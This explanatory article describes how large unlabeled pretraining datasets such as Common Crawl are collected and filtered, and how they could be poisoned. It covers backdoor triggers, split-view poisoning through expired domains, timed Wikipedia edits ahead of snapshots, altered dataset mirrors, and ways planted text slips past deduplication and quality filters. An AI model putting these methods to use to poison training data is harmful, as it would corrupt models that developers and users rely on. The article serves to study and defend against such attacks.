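# Common Crawl, JFT-300M and CEM500K: what large unlabeled pretraining datasets contain and how they could be poisoned

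## Unlabeled pretraining data and the ways it can be poisoned

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Chatbots are built on foundation models of text, and many systems that sort or search photographs are built on foundation models of images. The first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, usually uses an unlabeled dataset, which is a collection of text or images that no person has annotated. Examples include Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), JFT-300M (a private image collection at Google) and CEM500K (electron microscope images of cells). Such datasets can contain billions of items from unvetted sources, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that checking every item is impractical. Someone who wants to change how a model behaves can therefore try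 to plant material in the data, which researchers call data poisoning.

### Why developers train without labels

In supervised learning, the older approach, people label every training example with the right answer, such as "dog" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) write in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* that the main defect of this approach is that every new task needs its own large labeled dataset. Some labeling also requires an expert, such as finding the mitochondria in a microscope image.

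Self-supervised learning needs no human labels because it makes a training task out of the data itself. For text, the usual task is to predict the next word. Given the start of the sentence "Turn the screw until the chain stops rattling," up to and including "stops," the model assigns a probability to each word that could follow. The training program then adjusts the model so that "rattling" becomes slightly more probable in that position. Any text will do, because it already contains the correct next word. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, an earlier language model that Jia and colleagues use as their example, was trained on a similar task, in which its developers hid some tokens in a passage and the model learned to fill them in.

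Images have no next word, and one common substitute is to match two altered views of the same picture. This is contrastive learning, and SimCLR is a well-known version of it. The program draws a batch of $N$ images and alters each one twice at random, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colors, which gives $2N$ views. An encoder, a model that turns an image or text into a list of numbers, processes every view. Training then pulls the two views of one image together in the encoder's output and pushes the other views away. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the quantity to minimize is

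$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of numbers for view $i$ (SimCLR computes it with a small extra network on top of the encoder), $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close two lists are in direction, and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum runs over all views in the batch except $i$. The loss is small when a view is much closer to its partner than to any other view in the batch.

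The encoder learns without labels, by matching crops of the same picture. Two crops of a bicycle tend to share spokes and tubing, so the encoder learns to give similar numbers to similar objects. Training reinforces any feature that helps with the matching, which can include a small mark that someone has stamped on a few thousand pictures.

Developers accept data they have not checked because models pretrained on it perform well. OpenAI pretrained CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text, on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. These pairs count as unlabeled data because the text came with the images and was not written by annotators to label them. Jia and colleagues note that classifiers built on CLIP without any labeled training images were about as accurate as classifiers trained on many labels. Pretraining at this scale costs more than most users can afford,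 so a few companies do it and everyone else builds on the result. Jia and colleagues compare the pretrained model to an operating system and warn that it is a single point of failure, because a flaw in it can reach every product built on it.

### One page's way into a model

Suppose a hobbyist puts up a page about repairing bicycle gears, with a photograph. A crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, fetches the page. The saved copy, called a snapshot, stays the same even if the hobbyist later changes the page.

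Curators then turn the collected material into training data by selecting, deduplicating and filtering it. Their software might strip the menus from the page, find that three other sites have copied the text, keep one copy, and score it for quality. Curation removes much of the collected material.

The curator then keeps the dataset in-house or publishes it, either as files or as a list of web addresses. If it is a list, every later user has to fetch the hobbyist's photograph from the hobbyist's own server, perhaps years after the curator looked at it. Users of a file-based dataset download it from the official source or, if that is slow or closed to them, from whoever else offers a copy.

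In pretraining, the page contributes a few hundred next-word predictions among an enormous number of others, and the photograph becomes one image in a batch. Each leaves only a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Another developer may then adapt the model to a downstream task, the job it will be used for. A common method for an image encoder is to freeze it, add one or a few layers on top, and train only those layers on a modest labeled set. A language model usually goes through post-training, which turns it into an assistant. The people doing this later work often have no access to the pretraining data.

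### What an attacker may want

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting new samples or modifying existing ones. In supervised learning, a crude method is to switch labels, so that the model learns that a cat is a dog. Unlabeled data have no labels to switch, so the attacker has to poison the model through the text or images themselves.

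Attackers can have three aims. One is to lower the model's general quality. In an early case, researchers wrote spam full of long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to block good messages. Ordinary performance checks usually reveal this kind of damage, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, though possibly only after the developer has paid for the training.

A second aim is to make the model produce a particular error on chosen inputs, such as those about one person, product or question, and work normally otherwise. Average accuracy over thousands of test cases will hardly change, and Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against. The target can also be larger. Zhao and colleagues cite an attack that degrades a model's performance on a whole subgroup of the data without affecting its accuracy elsewhere.

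The remaining aim is a backdoor, planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or an image pattern. BadNets, which introduced the idea in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Testing the classifier on images without the patch does not reveal the backdoor. The attack also requires the trigger to appear again after training, in an input to the finished model.

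Jia and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for attacks on the training phase alone and treat backdoors separately, whereas Vassilev and colleagues count backdoor poisoning as one kind of poisoning. The second usage is more convenient for discussing datasets because a curator faces the same problem of planted material in both cases. The aims of these attacks can also overlap. The backdoor that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* severely damages a model's general accuracy, but only when the trigger appears.

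### Where an attacker can stand

What an attacker can do depends a great deal on where along the route the attacker gets access.

The easiest position for an attacker to reach is that of a contributor to the source, meaning anyone who can publish a web page or edit a wiki. There are many potential contributors. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that a single crawl covered 33.1 million registered domains and that 0.7 billion of its page addresses were new to the archive. But a contributor has little control over whether a page ends up in the dataset, since the crawler may never visit it or a filter may remove it. On sites that save snapshots on a known schedule, an attacker can improve the odds by making a malicious edit shortly before the snapshot, which then keeps the edit even if an editor removes it from the live page an hour later. This attack, called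 frontrunning poisoning, is one of the risks covered in guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote jointly with American, British and New Zealand agencies.

Datasets that consist of addresses can also be poisoned by someone who controls a listed address. If the hobbyist stops paying for the bicycle site, its domain name expires, and a stranger can buy it and serve a different picture from the old address to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. This attack, called split-view poisoning, avoids the curator's inspection because the curator inspected the harmless original. The guidance recommends that curators publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. Downloaders can then discard any file that doesn't match its published hash.

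An attacker may also alter a copy of a finished dataset and repost it. Wang and colleagues focus on this attack. Official downloads of very large datasets are slow, and some datasets are private or require permission, so unofficial mirrors circulate. Their attacker starts with a clean copy, adds a trigger to a limited number of items and offers the result for download. The attacker has no part in building the dataset and lacks the expertise to label it, but can see all of it, and so can choose which items to alter much more carefully than a contributor could. Wang and colleagues present this as a practical scenario and do not document a case of it. A commercial data vendor, another route that Zhao and colleagues list, could do the same to its customers. Hashes help here too, if the original publisher released them and the user compares them. They do not protect against a malicious contributor,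 because a page that was malicious from the start will still match its hash.

The last potential attacker is an insider at the organization that compiles the dataset or trains the model. An intruder with access to the organization's storage has much the same power. Insiders can poison data after the final filter has run, even if no public dataset is involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends that organizations protect data from the moment they take it in. Where feasible, they should keep it in a signed database that allows additions but no undetected changes, and they should abort a training run if the database fails verification.

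### Three datasets under one description

Wang and colleagues named Common Crawl, JFT-300M and CEM500K as examples of datasets developers use for self-supervised learning. The sizes given below for JFT-300M and CEM500K come from Wang and colleagues. The Common Crawl figures come from Common Crawl and are for its October 2026 crawl.

| Dataset | Kind of data | Size | Who holds it | Who can download it |
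|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 2.16 billion pages, 371.19 TiB uncompressed (about 408 terabytes), in one crawl | The Common Crawl Foundation | Anyone, from Amazon's cloud storage and in part from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data |
| JFT-300M | Images | 300 million images | Google | Nobody outside Google |
| CEM500K | Two-dimensional electron microscope images of cells | About 500,000 images, 25 gigabytes | Ryan Conrad and Kedar Narayan published it in 2021 | Anyone |

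Wang and colleagues put Common Crawl at 3 billion pages and about 380 terabytes, which is roughly the size of one crawl. The foundation now releases a new crawl about every month.

Wang and colleagues call all three "(more or less) curated" unlabeled datasets, but only CEM500K clearly fits both terms. Common Crawl is a raw crawl. Nearly all of the curation is done later by whoever turns it into training text, so two developers who both "use Common Crawl" may end up with very different data. JFT-300M has no human annotation, as Wang and colleagues say, but it does have labels, which Google produced by machine.

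The access column also matters for poisoning. Wang and colleagues' attacker, who reposts a dataset, needs a clean copy to start from, which is easy to get for CEM500K and very hard to get for JFT-300M. A copy of Common Crawl is also easy to get, but an attacker can more easily contribute poisoned data to it by putting up a web page.

### Three questions to ask of every case

Warnings about poisoned training data often conflate whether planted material gets into the dataset, whether it survives curation, and whether it changes the finished model. Establishing one of these does little to establish the next.

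Common Crawl's staff analyzed 584,107 llms.txt files from the July 2026 crawl. Websites use these files to describe themselves to language models. A few of the files analyzed contained prompt injections, text written so that an AI system will take it as an instruction. Hostile text therefore does get into the archive. Whether any of those files ended up in a training set depends on each developer's filters, and even if they did, they may not have affected a model.

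Experiments often begin with training data that is already poisoned. Wang and colleagues put their triggers directly into the training images, which is a sensible way to study how poisoned data affects a model but doesn't test whether the data would be collected and survive filtering. The remaining obstacles depend on the attacker. A contributor still has to get poisoned data past the crawler and the filters, while someone who reposts a finished dataset avoids both but must persuade a developer to download the copy.

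The answer to the third question also depends on the poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. The rate needs a unit, because one very long document may be a millionth of the documents in a dataset but a much larger share of its tokens. The answer also depends on when the model is tested. Large language models go through several stages of training, and each one can weaken what an earlier stage put in, so a test straight after pretraining may find a planted behavior that users of the finished assistant would never encounter.

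## Common Crawl: what it contains and how it becomes training text

The Common Crawl Foundation is an American nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007. It says its archive holds over 300 billion pages, in a description reproduced in beSpacific's *Common Crawl*. According to *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), a message to the foundation's mailing list, the aim is a dataset that represents the open web in language, community and culture. Developers of language models want a much narrower dataset. For Dolma 3, a recent training corpus with an unusually complete public record, developers started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and used at most one in 80 of them.

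### How a page gets into a crawl

Common Crawl's program, CCBot, fetches pages for about two or three weeks each month. Common Crawl reports that it ran from August 7 to 20, 2026, and saved pages from 40.2 million hosts (individually named sites, such as a single blog).

No crawl covers the whole web, so whether a page is included depends heavily on the list of addresses that CCBot works from. In announcements of older crawls, Common Crawl names several sources for that list: the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, samples from sitemaps (files in which a site lists its own pages), and sites in less-represented languages. Volunteers also suggest addresses. When Common Crawl asked native speakers to check the quality of these suggestions, it reported over 4,700 non-English addresses from 67 people.

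CCBot limits how fast it fetches from any one server and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because of these limits. The domains with the most pages in a crawl are also not necessarily the most important ones. In Hugging Face's breakdown of the April 2026 crawl, blog hosts and other sites for user-written content had the most pages, because every blog on Google's Blogger service counts toward the single domain blogspot.com. About 90% of the crawl was HTML pages, and the rest included tens of millions of PDFs.

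The monthly crawls of 2026 range from 1.97 billion pages in March to 2.3 billion in January, according to Common Crawl. Wang and colleagues' figure of 3 billion pages must describe an older crawl, since the largest one since August 2025 had 2.61 billion. The October 2026 crawl has fewer pages than theirs but more data, perhaps partly because Common Crawl raised the size at which it cuts off files from 1 mebibyte to 5 in March 2025.

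All these figures count captures, so if CCBot fetches the same text from two addresses, both copies count. Common Crawl's estimates of unique addresses and unique texts are lower.

Common Crawl also labels the language of each page with a program called Compact Language Detector 2, which can recognize 160 languages and name up to three per page. To calculate the language shares it publishes, the foundation counts only HTML pages and uses only the first language the program returns for each. A Danish article with a few English comments underneath would normally count as Danish.

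### Raw pages, metadata and extracted text

Each crawl comes in three main file formats. WARC files hold the web servers' responses, including the HTML, and take up 84.78 tebibytes compressed for the August 2026 crawl. WAT files (13.92 tebibytes) hold metadata, such as server headers, page descriptions and links. WET files (5.84 tebibytes) hold plain text that Common Crawl extracted from the HTML.

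Common Crawl also publishes an index with one row per captured page, which gives the page's address, language, file type and position in the WARC files. Anyone can search the index without downloading the archive, so an attacker who has put up a page to poison training data can check whether the crawl captured it.

WET files are the easiest starting point for a training corpus, and *OpenWebMath* (2023) lists two well-known pipelines that use them, CCNet and C4. But the quality of the extraction matters. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, compared WET text with the output of Resiliparse and Trafilatura, two programs that extract text from the raw HTML. After the same rule-based filtering, both programs beat the WET files by at least 2.5 points on CORE, the paper's combined benchmark score. They performed about equally well, but Resiliparse ran eight times as fast, so the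 DCLM team chose it.

Extraction is also the first step that can remove planted text, because the program may mistake a passage for part of a menu or footer and drop it.

### Owners who refuse, and what remains

A site owner can block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, with two lines in robots.txt. The block works only because Common Crawl chooses to honor it, and it applies only to future visits. Owners can also send a legal request, and since 2025 Common Crawl has published a list of every such request it has received.

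Some large publishers have blocked Common Crawl through robots.txt. The data vendor Bright Data searched one 2026 crawl and found only robots.txt files for theguardian.com and several other major news domains, according to Plushcap's *Internet Archive vs Common Crawl vs web archive*. This is a secondhand account of a vendor's spot check and doesn't show how common such blocks are across the web, but it does show that a block can keep a whole newspaper out of a crawl.

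Publishers and Common Crawl disagree about what the archive holds. In November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner into paywalled journalism in the archive. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the archive contains millions of news articles that readers typically have to pay for, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon are among the companies able to train on them. Common Crawl says that it does not go behind paywalls. The two sides might describe the same crawl differently because some news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers. A crawler that saves the HTML without running the script will keep the whole article without logging in or breaking any access control.

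Common Crawl replied that Reisner's article made false and misleading claims, including that the organization had "lied to publishers." American courts are split on the underlying question of whether training on copyrighted material is fair use, according to a report relayed by beSpacific.

The recent blocks change little for models trained on old crawls. The Dolma 3 team used 104 crawls that end in December 2024, so an article that CCBot saved in 2019 could be in the corpus even if its publisher blocks the crawler today. But if a newspaper has blocked CCBot since 2025, a corpus built from later crawls will cover events since then through other sites, including any that copy or paraphrase the newspaper.

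Other site owners want to be in the archive. On its blog, Common Crawl tells businesses that their content needs to be in AI training data if they want customers to find it, and warns search marketers that they may be blocking CCBot without knowing it. In 2026 the foundation released a free guide to checking whether AI systems can reach a site. Publishers that sell their text therefore have a reason to leave the crawl, while companies that use text to sell something else have a reason to stay. If both keep acting on those reasons, new crawls will hold less professional journalism and more marketing. That would make planted promotional claims harder to spot, since more ordinary promotion would surround them.

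It is hard to tell from the crawl totals how far this has gone. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts, and the October 2026 crawl had 17% fewer pages. Blocking may explain part of the drop, but the size of a crawl also depends on how the foundation runs its crawler, and the announcements give no cause.

### From 252.6 billion documents to a training mix

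*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, turned Common Crawl into Dolma 3, the training text for its Olmo 3 language models. The institute released the data and code along with the models, so readers can follow a page such as the hobbyist's guide to bicycle gears through nearly every step.

| Step for web pages in Dolma 3 | Documents left | Removed at this step |
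|---|---|---|
| Text extraction from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | |
| Rule-based filters, English only | 38.8 billion | 84.6% of documents |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% of documents |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 billion | 23% of documents |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 14% of text bytes |
| Selection by topic and quality | At most 3.15 billion | At least two thirds of documents |

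**Text extraction.** Ettinger and colleagues extracted text from the raw HTML with Resiliparse, as the DCLM team did, and reused DCLM's extracted text where it existed. The hobbyist's instructions come out as plain text, without most of the menus and page layout.

The software checks the page's address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It then discards documents that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves heavily or contain common spam phrases. A small classifier identifies the language, and only English documents are kept. Ettinger and colleagues give a single figure, 84.6%, for all these filters, so we can't tell how much of the loss is spam and how much is good text in Hindi or Spanish.

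The cutoffs for these filters are judgment calls that vary between teams. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dolma 3 filters, rerun for its experiments, require a document to have an estimated probability of more than 0.65 of being English and at least two common English function words. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes another corpus made from Common Crawl, uses a threshold of 0.3 for a similar language classifier. A page with English instructions and a long German parts list might be kept for one corpus and thrown out of the other.

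**Exact copies.** CCBot may have fetched the bicycle page in dozens of the 104 crawls. If the extracted text is identical each time, the copies all have the same hash, and the software keeps one. This step removes 67% of the remaining documents but very little unique text. Much of what the table shows as discarded is therefore another copy of text that the pipeline keeps.

**Near copies.** If another site has reposted the guide with a different header, the hashes no longer match, so the software has to measure how similar the documents are. It treats each one as a set of short overlapping pieces of text. The Jaccard similarity of sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in both together:

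$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Calculating this for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. MinHash, the standard shortcut, gives every possible piece a random number through a hash function $h$ and records only the lowest number in each document. For a random $h$,

$$P\big(\min h(A) = \min h(B)\big) = J(A,B)$$

because the piece with the lowest number in the combined set is equally likely to be any of them, and the two minimums match exactly when that piece is in both documents. By repeating this with many hash functions, the software gets a short signature for each document, and it can group documents whose signatures agree often enough. For FineWeb, an English corpus that Hugging Face made from Common Crawl, the settings target pairs that are at least 75% similar. The Dolma 3 team added a direct check of the Jaccard similarity within each group of web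 pages.

From each group, the Dolma 3 software keeps the document with the latest crawl date. This is a sensible way to get up-to-date pages, but it also means that someone could, in principle, repost the bicycle guide with one dangerous sentence changed and have the altered copy replace the original. The swap would not always happen, because the team split the corpus into 32 parts and compared documents only within each part. Ettinger and colleagues do not discuss the swap as an attack.

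Standard text, such as a long copyright notice, can appear on thousands of otherwise different pages. The software deletes repeats of passages that are 500 bytes or longer, keeping at least one copy. It also deletes short stretches of text between two long repeated passages.

These choices vary even within one institute. The earlier *Dolma* (2024) removed duplicate URLs, then documents with the same text, and then repeated paragraphs, which accounted for 19.1% of the characters in the web data. It matched paragraphs of any length, whereas Dolma 3 matches only those of at least 500 bytes.

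One classifier sorts the surviving pages into 24 topics, and another gives each page a quality score. The team then divides each topic into 20 equal bands by score, which makes 480 groups.

The quality classifier uses fastText, a simple, fast method. It assigns a list of numbers to each word or short word sequence, averages the lists over the document and computes a score from the average. The team trained it to tell "good" examples from ordinary web text. The good examples came from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and from collections of conversations and instructions for AI assistants. A page therefore counts as high-quality if its wording resembles a helpful answer, so the bicycle guide would probably score well.

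A chatty page about derailleurs might do worse under the classifier for FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb for educational text, because that classifier scores documents from 0 to 5 on academic topics and polished content (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Rule-based filters can also work against the classifier. *Nemotron-CC* reports that the usual ones removed 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had rated as high quality. *Dolma* calls the selection criteria in such filters "inherently ideological," since someone has to decide what good text is.

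These steps left about 8 trillion tokens of web text, and the team then had to decide how much to use from each topic. They trained many small models, of 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures and used the results to fit a statistical model that predicts how well a model trained on any given mixture will do on a set of tasks. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance, limiting each category to roughly four to seven repetitions. Within each topic, they gave more weight to higher-scoring pages.

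The mix contains 3.15 billion web documents. That count appears to include repetitions, because some smaller sources have more documents in the mix than in the pool. One of them is FineMath, a set of mathematical pages that also comes from Common Crawl. It has 34.1 billion tokens in the pool and 152 billion in the mix, so the model trained on each of its pages about four and a half times on average. A poison rate estimated from the number of planted pages in the pool could therefore be several times too low if the pages land in a group the team sampled heavily, or several times too high if they land in one it left out.

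### How much developers depend on it

Graf and colleagues put Common Crawl at 100% of both DCLM and FineWeb and 97% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool. Its share of Dolma 3 is lower when measured in tokens or in the final mix. Common Crawl supplies 87% of the pool's tokens, because the academic PDFs in the pool are much longer than the typical web page. In the final mix, it supplies 81% of the documents and 76.1% of the tokens, and FineMath adds another 2.56% of the tokens.

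The token count in the final mix is the most relevant figure for training, because the model learns from tokens. By that measure, Common Crawl still provides more than three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The PDFs, which the institute collected with its own crawler, are the next largest source at 13.6%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

Much less is known about closed models. OpenAI wrote in its 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 that most of its data came from raw Common Crawl with only quality-based filtering, according to a quotation in the Wikipedia article *Common Crawl Foundation*, but that model is now six years old. The Atlantic's list of companies shows how widely developers are thought to use the archive, but not what share of any current model's data comes from it.

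Ettinger and colleagues note that even the developers of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not reveal what they used for pretraining. So for most of the models people use, an outsider cannot tell which crawls the developer used, how the filters worked or what replaced the pages that publishers withdrew. A large company could also have crawled the web itself, as the Allen Institute did for its PDFs. In that case, blocking only CCBot would not keep a publisher's pages out of the company's crawl, and the crawl may include an attacker's page that is missing from Common Crawl.

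Knowing about the open corpora is still useful because their recipes are similar. Dolma 3's rules closely follow DCLM's, which build on the filters from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. Closed developers probably use similar steps, but they may also have unpublished checks, including checks for poisoning.

### Filters for poor text are not filters for hostile text

Some, but not all, planted material has little chance of surviving a pipeline that discards over 98% of its documents. If an attacker puts up ten thousand identical pages, removing exact copies leaves only one. Pages of random symbols will fail the rules on letters and function words, and pages stuffed with a product name are likely to fail the rule on repetition.

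But these are side effects of filters that developers designed to save computing power and improve benchmark scores. The filters measure length, repetition, language and resemblance to good writing. No step checks whether a claim is true or whether its author means well. The closest thing to a test of the author is the blocklist of addresses, which covers spam and adult sites and will not contain a domain that an attacker registered last month.

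A deliberate error in the bicycle guide, such as telling readers to loosen a bolt that holds the wheel on, would barely change the guide's fastText quality score, because "tighten the bolt" and "loosen the bolt" have almost the same words. The false version is also just as long, still in English and no more repetitive. *Dolma*'s curators used a classifier for toxic language, which tagged 1.01% of the data for removal, but a calm, well-written false instruction doesn't count as toxic.

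Deduplication can miss short passages that are repeated across many pages. The minimum length for removing a repeated passage is 500 bytes, or about 80 English words at roughly six bytes per word, including the space. If someone posts the same 40-word comment under thousands of unrelated articles, the comment is too short to be removed as a repeated passage, and the pages differ too much to be removed as exact or near copies.

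Finally, an attacker can test text against the quality classifiers before planting it, because the institute published them along with the data. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the public filtering tools while drafting the text. In simulations, they replaced real comments on web pages with planted ones and found no significant effect on whether the pages passed extraction and quality filtering. Most of the pages that failed would have failed anyway.

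## How outsiders' text can enter Common Crawl and Wikipedia snapshots

Filters apply only to text that a crawler or snapshot has already saved. An outsider can get text saved by taking over an abandoned site, editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot, commenting on other people's pages or publishing pages in bulk. The published figures for the first three methods are estimates, because the researchers did not plant any text. Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, is a documented case of bulk publishing, but researchers disagree about whether it has influenced chatbots.

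### Abandoned sites with new owners

Someone who buys the bicycle site's expired domain can post different repair instructions at the old address. CCBot already has that address, so it may return and save the new page in a later crawl. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this attack in an appendix. The 2024 revision still refers readers to an appendix on Common Crawl but no longer contains the discussion.

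The attack resembles split-view poisoning, except that Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner can change what goes into later crawls but not the copies already in the archive. Since nobody moderates the pages, the attacker has no deadline and only has to keep the domain. The attacker can also add pages and subdomains for the crawler to discover, so the attack isn't limited to addresses that existed before.

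Carlini and colleagues write that a bought domain "will be re-crawled," but they did not try to get text into Common Crawl this way, and their evidence is weak. They looked up how Common Crawl had treated some expired domains they had bought for their research. One domain accounted for over 90% of the recorded responses, while others had relatively little traffic over three years. The team thinks that CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, gives lower priority to sites that stop working. But the team had deliberately set its domains to return errors, so the low traffic is a poor guide to how CCBot would treat a domain with real pages. Reconnaissance is cheap, since the team scanned ten years of Common Crawl's index for $0.84.

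A small amount of planted text can become a large share of a dataset once curators have removed most of the other text. The paper's example is a crawl from autumn 2022 with 3.15 billion pages and 380 tebibytes of content, which fits the figures that Wang and colleagues gave for Common Crawl. One megabyte of planted text would make up $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ of that crawl. Researchers curated CC-100, a multilingual text collection, from Common Crawl. If all of the same megabyte got through that curation, it would make up, measured in bytes, 0.0012% of the English text but 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. The Oromo figure implies that the whole Oromo corpus is only about 10 megabytes.

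Publishing a hash of each page would not help, because there is no trusted original to compare a new page with. In their 2024 revision, Carlini and colleagues add that no curator checks the pages for malicious changes and that an honest owner may rewrite a page completely. They suggest trusting material only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites. But this rule would also discard a lot of accurate specialist information that appears on only one site.

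A narrower check would be to compare a site's pages across crawls and look up when the domain last changed owners. Carlini and colleagues looked for both changed content and a new owner when they searched image datasets for past attacks. A text curator who found both could drop the later pages and keep the older captures.

Common Crawl is unlikely to check for bought domains, so whoever turns the crawl into training text has to do it. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), Common Crawl holds that less curation allows more research, and it deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive for people who study it. The prompt injections that its staff found in the July 2026 crawl suggest that hostile text still enters the archive.

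### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Unlike Common Crawl, Wikipedia has moderators, and volunteers undo much of its vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so developers usually train on the regular snapshots it offers of all its articles, called dumps. If an attacker can predict when the snapshot program will copy a given article, they can edit it just beforehand, and the dump will keep the edit even if volunteers soon undo it. This is called frontrunning poisoning.

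When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the timing was easy to predict. A snapshot of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and the 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several copies of the program ran side by side, and each worked through its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published live statistics on the progress of each snapshot, and the speed was much the same every time. An article that the program copied nine hours into one snapshot would therefore come up about nine hours into the next:

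$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which the program copies article $i$, $t_0$ is the time at which the snapshot starts, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot. Most predictions were off by no more than about 30 minutes. The copying times in earlier snapshots were also uncertain, by up to 27 minutes on average, so the team assumed that an attacker could predict the copying time to within about an hour.

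Wikipedia editors often undo bad edits within an hour. Carlini and colleagues went through 18 months of edits, picked out those whose comments contained words such as "revert," and measured how long after the previous edit each one came. Editors had undone about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but about 32% had lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day, which raised the average to 2.5 hours.

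The team then combined the two measurements. A malicious edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, and it also fails if an editor undoes it before the program gets there. For a set of articles $D$, the share of edits that succeed is at least

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat t_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\big] \cdot \Big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}\big(\hat t_i + a;\ t_i^{\text{high}}\big)\Big)$$

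The attacker edits article $i$ at its predicted copying time $\hat t_i$, shifted by the same amount $a$ for every article. The true copying time lies between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The first factor is 1 if the edit comes early enough and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the chance that an editor undoes it in time. At the best value of $a$, the result is 6.5%. This is far below 32% because an edit counts only if it comes before the earliest time at which the program might have copied the article and survives until the latest.

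Carlini and colleagues' figure of 6.5% for English Wikipedia is more realistic as the average chance that one well-timed malicious edit ends up in the snapshot. They describe it as the share of articles an attacker could poison, but poisoning that many would take a malicious edit to every article within about a day, and they acknowledge that limits on editing rates and bans on IP addresses would likely prevent this. At a 6.5% chance per edit, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to poison 250 articles, which is still a lot to get past volunteers in a day.

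The team also chose the best value of $a$ with hindsight, which somewhat overstates the attack's success. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker could repeat an edit after someone undid it. The measured delays come only from edits that someone eventually undid. An attacker doesn't need to time a plausible error that no editor notices, because it will still be there for later snapshots.

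The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 non-English Wikipedias and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict the timing more closely. Some very small Wikipedias got low estimates, partly because they had too few edits to show precisely when the program had copied each article. The strict formula counts few attacks as successes when that timing is uncertain.

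How much a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot matters depends on how much of the dataset comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, but Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied only 0.04% of the tokens in the Dolma 3 training mix. Multilingual datasets tend to rely on Wikipedia more than English ones do, so poisoned text would often make up a larger share of the data in the languages that are easier to poison.

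A single edit can also do damage outside language models. DBpedia is a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia snapshots, and people query it directly. In an example from the 2023 version, a small edit could add an innocent person to the list of politicians who were gang members. The false entry might stay for months, since such databases are rarely updated.

The team made no edits to Wikipedia and told researchers at Wikimedia about the problem before publishing. They proposed two defenses. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when a given article would be copied. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and editors need 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, this protects about $1 - 2.5/24$, or roughly 90%, of articles from a single malicious edit. Or Wikimedia could copy the articles, wait, and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing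 the snapshot. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The corrections have to come from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

Both defenses depend on someone noticing the bad edit. They are weaker for articles that few people watch and for languages with few moderators, and an attacker with many accounts could keep restoring the edit. Curators could also protect themselves without waiting for Wikimedia. Wikipedia records the time of every edit, so a curator with access to old versions could use the latest version of each article that had stood for several days. The training text would be slightly out of date, which hardly matters for a model that takes months to build.

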